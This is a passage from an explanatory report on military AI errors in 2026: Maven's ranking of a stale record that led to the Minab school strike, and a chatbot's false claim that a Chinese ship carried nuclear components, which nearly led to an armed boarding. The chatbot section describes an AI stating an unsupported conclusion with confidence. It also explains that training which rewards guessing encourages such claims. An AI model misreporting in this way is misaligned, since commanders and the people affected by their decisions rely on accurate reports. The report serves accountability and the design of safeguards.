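Researchers have so far added more analysis than evidence. Rehak and the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock argued in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war, but Rehak credits journalists for what is known about the system's data. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) repeats the 10% error rate, citing earlier publications. Readers who see the figure in several papers could easily think that several teams had measured it.

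Ben Daniel makes the larger claim that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The rate of strikes is consistent with this, but much of the early bombing did not need Lavender. In the first five days, half of the targets were what the army calls "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings. Abraham's sources also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs, while another said the list of men to track at home grew to tens of thousands some weeks into the war. To work out Lavender's share of the deaths, investigators would need the military's record of each strike, including the target's score, the threshold that day and the time an analyst spent on the file.

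## The strike on the school in Minab in 2026

Outdated records can also lead to mistaken targets, as Lavender's guesses about people did. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The building had once been part of the adjacent naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American intelligence still listed it as a military site. Staff entered it into Palantir's Maven Smart System with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day.

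Officials say the Pentagon has nearly finished its inquiry, but it had not released the findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Almost everything the public knows about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may work for the organisations that made the mistakes.

### The death toll

That Saturday was a school day, and when bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, teachers in Minab called parents to collect their children early, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. One father picked up his ten-year-old son but left two young relatives, who said their own father was coming, and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

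Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. The lowest comes from Minab's prosecutor. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) lists the victims in that count: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name. The New York Times (2026) reported a higher Iranian figure in March, and the highest figure, 182, comes from *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Cohen.

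| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reports it | 168 | Most |
| Iranian officials in early March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports it | 182 | 168 |

CNN's figure probably counts the adults twice by mistake, because the 168 in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) already includes pupils, teachers and other staff. UN investigators later attributed at least 178 deaths to this strike and another that killed 22, which again leaves 156 for the school. A range of 156 to 168 is the best supported, because Airwars could identify nearly all of the people counted.

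### From an old record to a ranked target

Project Maven's image recognition is used to find objects that nobody has listed yet, while fixed targets such as bases and headquarters usually come from records that analysts compile in peacetime. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps the main records in MIDB, a database that dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, maintains a list of possible targets that has grown over decades, and military lawyers review it.

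Maven combines such records with satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on a single map. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), a user can ask for all targets of one type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the software rank them by strategic importance. When the user picks one, the software identifies the unit best placed to strike it and suggests weapons and a line of attack. CSIS adds that users can compare the options by distance, fuel and time to strike before giving the order in the same program. After the attack, Maven can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

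Palantir's representatives told Rozouvan, the author of *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, that the company can automate parts of this process until a person only has to approve the target. Even without that degree of automation, building a target list now takes minutes instead of hours. Staff who assembled a file by hand might have noticed something odd about the site in Minab, though they might equally have copied the label.

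As far as public accounts show, the system ranked sites as if every label were correct. A site labelled as a naval headquarters would rank high whether an analyst had last checked it a month ago or ten years ago. Suppose 0.2% of listed sites turn civilian every year. Of 1,000 records checked a year ago, about two are now wrong, but of 1,000 last checked ten years ago, about 20 are. A user who sees only the label and the rank cannot tell which group a record belongs to.

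Several agencies share responsibility for keeping the label correct. The DIA supplies the record. If it is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Central Command officers must then check what they receive. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data", and two people familiar with its contracts agree that the government has primary responsibility for data quality. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) takes these statements from a Bloomberg investigation published in September.

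When several organisations share a check, each can assume that another has done it. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to locate what it thought was a Yugoslav arms agency, and an airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. According to the New York Times, the CIA's director later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff was overstretched. Outdated data can therefore cause a disaster without any AI. In Minab, Maven may have added speed and a mistaken belief that someone had checked the data.

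### How the record stayed wrong

The school was visible in public sources. Satellite images from 2013 show it in the same compound as the base, and by 2016 a fence separated the two. Nearby watchtowers were also removed, three public entrances were opened, and the walls were painted pink and blue. A commercial image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

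Out-of-date imagery, which officials blame for the strike, does not fully explain it. The pictures were reportedly seven years old, so they would date from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the playground were already there. Either the analysts did not recognise what they were looking at, or nobody looked at the pictures again to check what the site was.

In 2019, one analyst noticed changes at the site and logged remarks about them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to MIDB, so the remarks never reached the people who built the strike list. Others later reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. The entry may have gone uncorrected for so long partly because the DIA had given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea.

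The error then reached Central Command, where some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg. Nobody has explained why they believed this. To those users, a target without a flag appeared to have passed a check, when no check had taken place.

The command had also lost most of the people who checked whether targets might be civilian. Its team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and such teams across the Pentagon had lost about 90% of their staff in recent years, leaving fewer than 20 people. None of them looked at the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the centre's work on no-strike lists, which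 name protected places such as schools and hospitals. He also said that staff already knew the list was out of date when he was there, so the cuts removed people who were trying to fix an existing problem.

Because the administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg's sources say this pace left less time for further confirmation. Staff had already increased the workload in the weeks before the war by adding hundreds of locations to the target lists, according to a Washington Post report cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. American doctrine includes an optional procedure, target vetting, to check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.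 Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

### Conflicting accounts of the cause

People blamed AI within days of the strike, but the blame later shifted away from it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor in March, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for target lists. Albergotti's sources, mostly former officers, said that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, but would have chosen the Minab compound long in advance. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

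Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of a system set up to run such searches, but the system in use that day had the site on its list and recommended it.

Bloomberg's sources put more of the blame on reliance on Maven. Their account explains why nobody caught the error, which is consistent with the claim that people created it. It also deserves more weight on that point than the March reports, because Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in the review after it was largely complete. The March reports appeared within three weeks of the strike, before investigators had submitted their findings.

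CNN's account is harder to fit with Bloomberg's. According to The New Arab's summary, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had alerts that prompted staff to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said that senior commanders ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. If that is right, the military did have software that flagged stale records, and people overrode it.

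Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different people or different programs. Commanders may have seen alerts in the older platform while staff working in Maven saw none, perhaps because the records reached Maven without their warnings. There is no public account of whether this happened. The remedy depends on the answer, because engineers can add a missing warning in a few weeks, but a better warning does little good if commanders are free to ignore it.

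Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. This is plausible in a narrow sense, because Maven ranked the record it received, much as Aegis correctly measured the Iranian airliner's altitude in 1988. But users of a targeting system need to know what it does not check, and some of Maven's users were wrong about that. Palantir shares responsibility for the misunderstanding if its training or display encouraged it, and Central Command shares responsibility if it never told its staff what Maven does not check.

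Everyone quoted has a stake in who is blamed for the strike. Palantir has a contract with a ceiling above $1 billion to protect, commanders would rather blame a database than their own haste, and intelligence agencies would rather blame the commanders. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, including some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters.

Even the building's label in the database is in some doubt. In March, one person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that the building was an approved target identified as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Later reports agree that the database listed it as a naval or Revolutionary Guard facility. The early accounts may simply have been confused, or different agencies may have held different records of the same building. If so, comparing the records before the strike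 would have exposed the contradiction.

### What Claude did

Late in 2024 the military connected Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven. Accounts of its role differ. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Albergotti writes that it quickly scans and summarises documents. Klare attributes the ranked lists to Maven and Claude together.

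The Decoder's figure looks doubtful because it matches the number of targets that American forces hit that day. Someone may have applied a statement about the whole targeting system to the language model alone. The other descriptions overlap, since a model that summarises files and picks out points of interest can influence a target list without choosing any target itself.

None of these accounts shows that Claude had any part in selecting the school. If it did summarise the file, it would probably have repeated the military label, unless the file also held the analyst's remarks or a page from the school's website. Investigators could find out by checking which documents the model received about the site and what it wrote. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace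 it, but their models will depend on the same records.

### The unpublished inquiry

On 7 March President Donald Trump said he thought Iran had carried out the strike, and he later said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. By 11 March investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that Central Command had used outdated DIA data to set the missile's coordinates. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

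An American general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command, whose own conduct the report covers, has held it since. An official told CNN that the report was delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved many layers. Bloomberg reported a different reason in October. According to an account of its story in Crust News, a strongly partisan outlet, Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The report reportedly blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and over-reliance on AI. The elections have passed, and the report is still unreleased. After the 2021 drone strike on civilians in Kabul, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its operations in less than a month.

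By early July, the military had also not ordered the third stage of its damage assessment, which normally follows a notable strike. The first two stages, which establish what the missiles hit, were complete within a week. In the third, DIA analysts usually study all the available imagery and intelligence to explain what took place. One official said the independent inquiry replaced this stage, while Cohen's sources said the two could have run side by side. The sources also said Central Command had restricted what investigators learned from their interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still planning strikes on Iran could have used it.

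Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks an answer afterwards, whether it came from a person or a machine. By that standard, the secrecy is harmful because Maven is spreading fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. About half of its users therefore had less than nine months' experience with it, and most of them have presumably never seen an official explanation of what went wrong in Minab.

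### Which change would have stopped the strike

Each fault suggests its own remedy. The answers in this table are judgements based on the press accounts, and the inquiry could overturn them.

| Change | Would it have stopped this strike? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Link the intelligence databases | Probably, if someone had read the 2019 remarks and acted on them | Years of software work, and more conflicting notes to resolve |
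| Bar strikes based on old records | Very probably, if staff had to look at a current image | Some real targets miss the first day |
| Keep ten civilian-harm reviewers | Perhaps, if they had received the file | Nine more salaries, and time for each review |
| Slow the tempo | Only if staff had used the time to check | Iranian forces gain time to hide or fire |
| Add Palantir's consistency checks | Probably, if they covered public maps or recent images | False alarms, and more trust in the software |

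How much a linked database would have helped depends on what the analyst wrote. An American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, which would normally take it off the list. Other accounts mention only changes at the site, and a busy targeting officer could easily overlook a remark about a new wall. A linked database also cannot help with a converted building that no analyst has noticed.

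More reviewers could have found the school in minutes with an ordinary map search. If a review takes half an hour, 1,000 sites take 500 hours. Working ten-hour days, a team of ten would finish in five days, while the one person left after the staffing cut would need 50. But reviewers can only check the files they receive, and they need the authority to delay a strike.

A slower first day would not have corrected the record, but it might have saved lives by luck, since parents were already collecting their children when the missiles hit. Delaying strikes on missile launchers and commanders could have been a serious military disadvantage because they can move. Planners could have kept the first day for mobile or immediately dangerous targets and left old fixed sites until someone had checked them. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day over its first 38 days, a third of the opening rate,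 so planners could have fitted these sites in later. They would have lost some surprise, since ships and sailors can leave a naval base once the war has begun.

After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 old records now describe civilian sites, and that the software flags 18 of them along with 5% of the real military sites. Staff then have 67 files to examine, which takes about 34 hours at half an hour each, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But two civilian sites remain unflagged. Staff who already believed that Maven checked for stale records will now have more reason to believe it, and may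 look even less carefully at those two.

Lewis said that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. Palantir may now be offering them without being asked, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection. Palantir had the features working within seven months, so they evidently did not require a scientific breakthrough, and their absence in February was a choice about what to build first.

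A firm rule against old records seems the most likely of the five changes to have stopped this strike. The other four rely on someone acting on information in a hurry, and according to CNN, commanders had a warning and went ahead. Under this rule, Maven could be set not to issue a strike order for a fixed site until an officer had looked at a recent image and recorded what it showed. A limit on the age of a record would be weaker, because a routine review can update the date without correcting a mistake. People reviewed the Minab building several times and didn't correct its entry.

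The rule would be hard to apply without preparation. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, so a strict age limit could have removed much of the list. Commanders would also need an exception for a launcher about to fire. But planners can do most of the work for fixed sites before a war, when a team of ten could recheck 1,000 of them in a week at the rate assumed above. American planners had worked on the Iranian list for years. Speed and care conflicted on 28 February largely because nobody had done this work earlier, as with the Patriot batteries in 2003.

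### The UN mission's legal finding

In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike that day on a sports hall in Lamerd, though Central Command denies carrying out that strike. The report is not legally binding, but prosecutors could use its findings in international courts.

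The panel concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building itself and had not strayed from the base, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as intentionally targeting the building. That is accurate, but an officer can deliberately target a building after misidentifying it, so the finding does not mean that anyone in the chain of command knew children were inside.

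The legal argument therefore depends on how carefully the military checked. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN panel agreed that the United States had failed in this duty and said the failure "went beyond mere negligence". It found that those responsible were reckless, meaning they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site and struck anyway.

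This makes the dispute between the press accounts legally important. If commanders dismissed repeated warnings that the intelligence was years out of date, as CNN's sources say, they knew of a risk, and the finding of recklessness is well supported. An analyst who honestly but wrongly believed that Maven had checked the record looks careless at most. Relying on software could therefore make a mistake more likely while weakening the case against the person who made it. It would not excuse the command, which decided how far its staff could rely on Maven and how many people would check the results.

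The panel wrote to the US government three times and got no reply. After publication, White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, but neither it nor Kelly addressed the evidence about the database.

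## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026

The database entry behind the Minab strike had been wrong for years before any software ranked it, but that spring an AI chatbot gave the US military a new false claim. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship when officials found that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

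### From the manifest to the boarding party

An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, which directs American special forces in that region, asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that the chatbot "fused together" open-source intelligence, which comes from public material, and secret signals intelligence from intercepted transmissions. The chatbot wrongly answered that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. The analyst missed the mistake, used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.

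Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Two of CNN's four unnamed sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials did not look into the report until just before the planned operation, when they discovered that the analyst had used AI and found the error about the cargo. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

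One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim is much less certain, because nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding. The Maritime Executive expected a significant diplomatic incident, which seems a safer guess.

All of this rests on one CNN investigation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and many other articles repeat CNN's account without adding witnesses. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) states that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story writes that they declined to comment. Either way, they neither confirmed nor denied the account to CNN.

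### What remains unknown

Nobody has named the chatbot, and TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* reports that it is unclear whether it was a commercial or a government product. An official told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial product with government intelligence added. The reported use of secret signals intelligence makes a government system more likely, since typing such material into a public chatbot would be a serious security breach. The Maritime Executive notes that older, cheaper chatbots hallucinate more often than the newest ones, and a government copy could be much older than the version on public sale.

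The cause of the error is also uncertain. Several outlets call it a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement by a model. CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the cargo, could also mean that the chatbot correctly repeated a source that was wrong. Or the cargo may have had both civilian and military uses, and the chatbot presented a possibility as a fact. Better sources would help only if a source was wrong. The military could find the cause from the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, if anyone saved it. CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying.

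### How a language model writes an unsupported claim

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text, or token, at a time. Clark (2025), in *The Dangers of Overreliance*, notes that tokens can be syllables or even smaller parts of words. Clark is a mathematics professor who once served as an intelligence officer in special operations units. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token it could write next, given all the text so far, and the software selects one, usually from among the likeliest. The probability of a whole answer with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is therefore

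P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁),

where each factor also depends on the question and any documents supplied with it.

These are probabilities of words, which can differ greatly from the probability that a claim is true. Suppose an answer has reached "The equipment is intended for", and the model gives "uranium" 40%, "industrial" 35% and all other words a combined 25%. If the software selects "uranium", all later words depend partly on that choice. The next sentences will probably discuss enrichment, because text about uranium equipment usually does. The analyst then reads a confident, consistent paragraph with no sign that "industrial" was almost as probable.

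Some ways of training a model make this worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "unknown", a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 by guessing and 0 by answering "unknown", so training on such scores encourages guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and "unknown" would be the better answer. Developers can also give the model the relevant documents and instruct it to answer only from them. This makes unsupported claims rarer, but the model still produces its answer token by token and can go beyond the documents. Asking the model to explain its answer is a weak check, since its stated reasons may leave out what influenced the answer.

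The risk was well known two years before the ship episode became public. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the agencies thought people should treat generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend".

### Why merged sources hide the fault

A chatbot can draw a false conclusion from accurate documents. In an invented example, a ship's manifest lists forty vacuum pumps. The manufacturer's website mentions that such pumps are used in chip factories and in uranium enrichment. In an intercepted call, someone refers to a "sensitive delivery" on the ship. A chatbot given all three documents might write that the ship is carrying pumps for uranium enrichment. Checking the documents one by one would not reveal the mistake, because it lies in how the chatbot connected them.

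The documents do raise the chance of a weapons shipment, but only slightly. Suppose that one in 500 shipments of these pumps goes to a weapons programme, and that a call like this is ten times as likely when it does. The chance that this shipment is one of them is then

10 / (10 + 499) ≈ 2%.

That might justify watching the ship, but hardly an armed boarding. The chatbot's sentence doesn't mention the 2%, so a commander who reads it has no reason to suspect that the figure is so low.

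Merging public and secret material also makes the report harder to verify. A reader who is allowed to see the finished report but not the intercept cannot check how much the conclusion depends on it. Part of the model's answer may also come from its training data rather than from any document the analyst could open.

An opponent could exploit this by publishing a false web page that a chatbot then combines with a real intercept, making the page look better supported. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were reducing leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone tried to deceive the analyst in the ship episode, and the false claim apparently came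 from the military's own use of AI.

### What each reader could see

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what people or software did to it. The table traces the claim about the cargo from one reader to the next. CNN's reporting supports the order of events and the report's ordinary appearance, but the table's account of what each person had in front of them is partly inference.

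| Handover | What the next reader could see | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to analyst | A fluent answer about the cargo | A link from the claim to the passage that supported it |
| Analyst to the AI that formatted the report | The answer, perhaps without the original documents | An instruction to keep every link and expression of doubt |
| Finished report to commanders | A report that looked like any other | A statement of confidence with reasons, and a label saying that AI produced the finding |
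| Commanders to boarding teams and aircrews | Orders, and presumably the alleged cargo | The name of someone who had checked the evidence |

The analyst had the best chance to catch the error. In the pump example, a link to the manifest would have shown the analyst the words "vacuum pumps" and nothing about enrichment. If the chatbot had invented the cargo, the analyst would have found no supporting passage.

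Formatting the analysis as a standard report may have done harm even if it didn't change the claim. In a chat window, readers can see that a chatbot wrote the answer. But for decades only people wrote standard reports, so that format suggests a trained analyst has weighed the evidence. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

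Each of these safeguards can also fail. A chatbot can link to a real document that does not support the claim, so someone has to read the document. A statement of confidence is useful only if it reflects the evidence, and a chatbot can write "high confidence" without any. An AI label can help commanders decide which reports to check, but they will soon stop noticing it if most reports carry one. A label might well have worked in this case, because the officials learned of the AI's role only when they looked into the report, which suggests that nothing on it made this obvious. A link is still the most useful of the three because it lets readers check the claim itself.

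People also lose track of where information came from when no AI is involved. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence relied heavily on false claims about mobile weapons laboratories from one defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled. The news about the ship also changed as journalists passed it on. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report, but CNN wrote that officials discovered this. A summary line in The Straits Times blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo and does not mention the chatbot. These writers could check CNN's article in seconds, but a commander who doubted the report about the ship had to find the analyst or the original intelligence.

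### Why officials caught it in time

A cargo ship travelling at 14 knots covers about 340 nautical miles in a day, which is slow enough for an aircraft or warship to follow it while analysts check the evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Delay could still have been harmful if the ship had been about to unload, but analysts could usually have spent an hour checking without losing the ship.

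Someone saved the Chinese ship by using the time available to examine the underlying intelligence. Planners could also have checked the building in Minab before the war, so having time was not enough by itself. It is not clear what prompted the check on the ship. It may have been a routine review of the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case the military's safeguard worked, though very late. But if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through.

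Boarding is also easier to reverse than a missile strike. If the team had found ordinary cargo, it could have left, and the mistake might not have killed anyone. But armed Americans would already have been on a Chinese ship, and a frightened crew might have resisted. Checking the documents first was far less risky than checking the cargo in person.

### Earlier errors and different rules

CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. Without a count or details, it is unclear how common they are. Even a count of known cases would leave out errors that nobody caught, which may stay in the files as facts.

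The sources also said that the armed forces had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets. Different parts of the government use different tools, under different orders and safety standards, The Jerusalem Post reports. This variety keeps a fault in one tool from affecting every unit and lets each unit adapt its checks to its own work. But when a report leaves the unit that wrote it, readers elsewhere do not know what checks that unit made. A common minimum set of checks for reports shared between units would solve most of this problem and still let units choose their own tools.

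Meanwhile, the use of AI is spreading. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers. According to a memo, the Pentagon was to give its three million civilian and military personnel leading AI models at all levels of classification. Analysts are reportedly under growing pressure to use AI to send out reports faster.

### Error rates, and using AI to check AI

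Nobody has identified the chatbot, so no published error rate can be matched to it. An average rate would also not show that alarming mistakes are passed on more widely than dull ones, which matters to a military user. If a chatbot mistakes tractor parts for pump parts, the report probably won't be passed on.

Suppose a chatbot reads the manifests of 10,000 ships, one of which is carrying weapons components. If the chatbot flags that ship and mistakenly flags 0.1% of the others, ten of its eleven alarms are false. Patriot's operators faced the same base-rate problem.

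AI could also reduce the number of false alarms. A second model could receive each alarm with the original documents and check each claim for a supporting passage. If it rejected eight of the ten false alarms and kept the real one, people would have three reports to examine, one of them correct. Software can compare thousands of claims with their sources without fatigue. The checks that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike have reportedly caught anomalies, which is some evidence that this approach works in military use. But two copies of the same commercial model may make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence, like that of the two Patriot batteries that both mistook a jet for a missile.

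Without a chatbot, nobody may have time to read 10,000 manifests, and a real weapons shipment could pass unnoticed. Bradley said that faster intelligence work with AI had made possible missions that special forces could not have carried out years ago. His evidence is about speed, and does not show that the analysis contains fewer errors. An agency could measure whether AI reduces errors with Joint Activity Testing, using files that contain planted errors.

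The result would depend partly on how analysts use the time they save. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (May 2026) reported that a Pentagon official wanted AI to help troops find and strike targets more quickly, while officials at Special Operations Command spoke of giving troops more time to focus. If a chatbot saves an analyst two hours on a report, the analyst could spend twenty minutes of that opening the sources, but under pressure to publish faster may start another report instead.

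## Rules for testing, approving and operating military AI

The analyst who sent the false report about the Chinese ship had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes. The Pentagon has much more detailed rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The most important is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon last revised the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Public reporting does not show whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rule. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how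 he would limit the risks if the rewrite shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. A commander can exercise judgement before launch, for example by limiting the area, time and type of target.

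The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. A defence official wrongly suggested otherwise in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, directed the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 revision. He told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

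An autonomous weapon needs two senior reviews on top of the tests and legal checks that every weapon goes through. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before development begins. Before troops receive it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers look for evidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, and that it will stop or prompt for instructions if it cannot stay within the commander's limits. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

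Applied to some familiar systems, the 2023 text gives these results:

| System | Who or what selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Operator | No, semi-autonomous |
| Aegis or Patriot in automatic mode, defending its ship or base | Computer, under supervision | Probably exempt, as local defence against sudden attack |
| Drone that searches for tanks and attacks them alone | Computer | Yes, twice |
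| Maven ranking a list of targets | Officer, from the list | No, because it is not itself a weapon |
| Chatbot writing an intelligence report | Nobody directly | No |

None of the American systems that contributed to the accidents and errors described so far would clearly have needed the senior reviews. The directive mainly addresses machines that fire by themselves. In Minab, people approved a target that software had recommended based on an old record.

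CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. A more cautious proposal, published in July 2026 by the online law journal Just Security, would keep the directive's structure and tighten the definitions of terms that people often confuse. The wider definition would close a gap, but three senior officials could not examine every AI tool. Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A workable rule might cover only software that nominates or ranks targets, and exclude payroll and maintenance tools.

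Britain takes a broader approach in the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which applies to military AI in general, including software that only advises people. It turns five ethical principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability) into duties that apply from design to use. Each defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. A tool like Lavender would fall under JSP 936 even if an officer approved every strike. However, general duties leave more to the judgement of the organisation that wants to use the tool, whereas the American reviews involve officials from outside the programme.

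### Why an approval goes out of date

Testers can show that a system is reliable only by trying it on many cases. If it makes errors independently at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So to be 95% confident that a detector mislabels fewer than one object in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases without a mistake, and to show that it mislabels fewer than one in a million, they need about three million.

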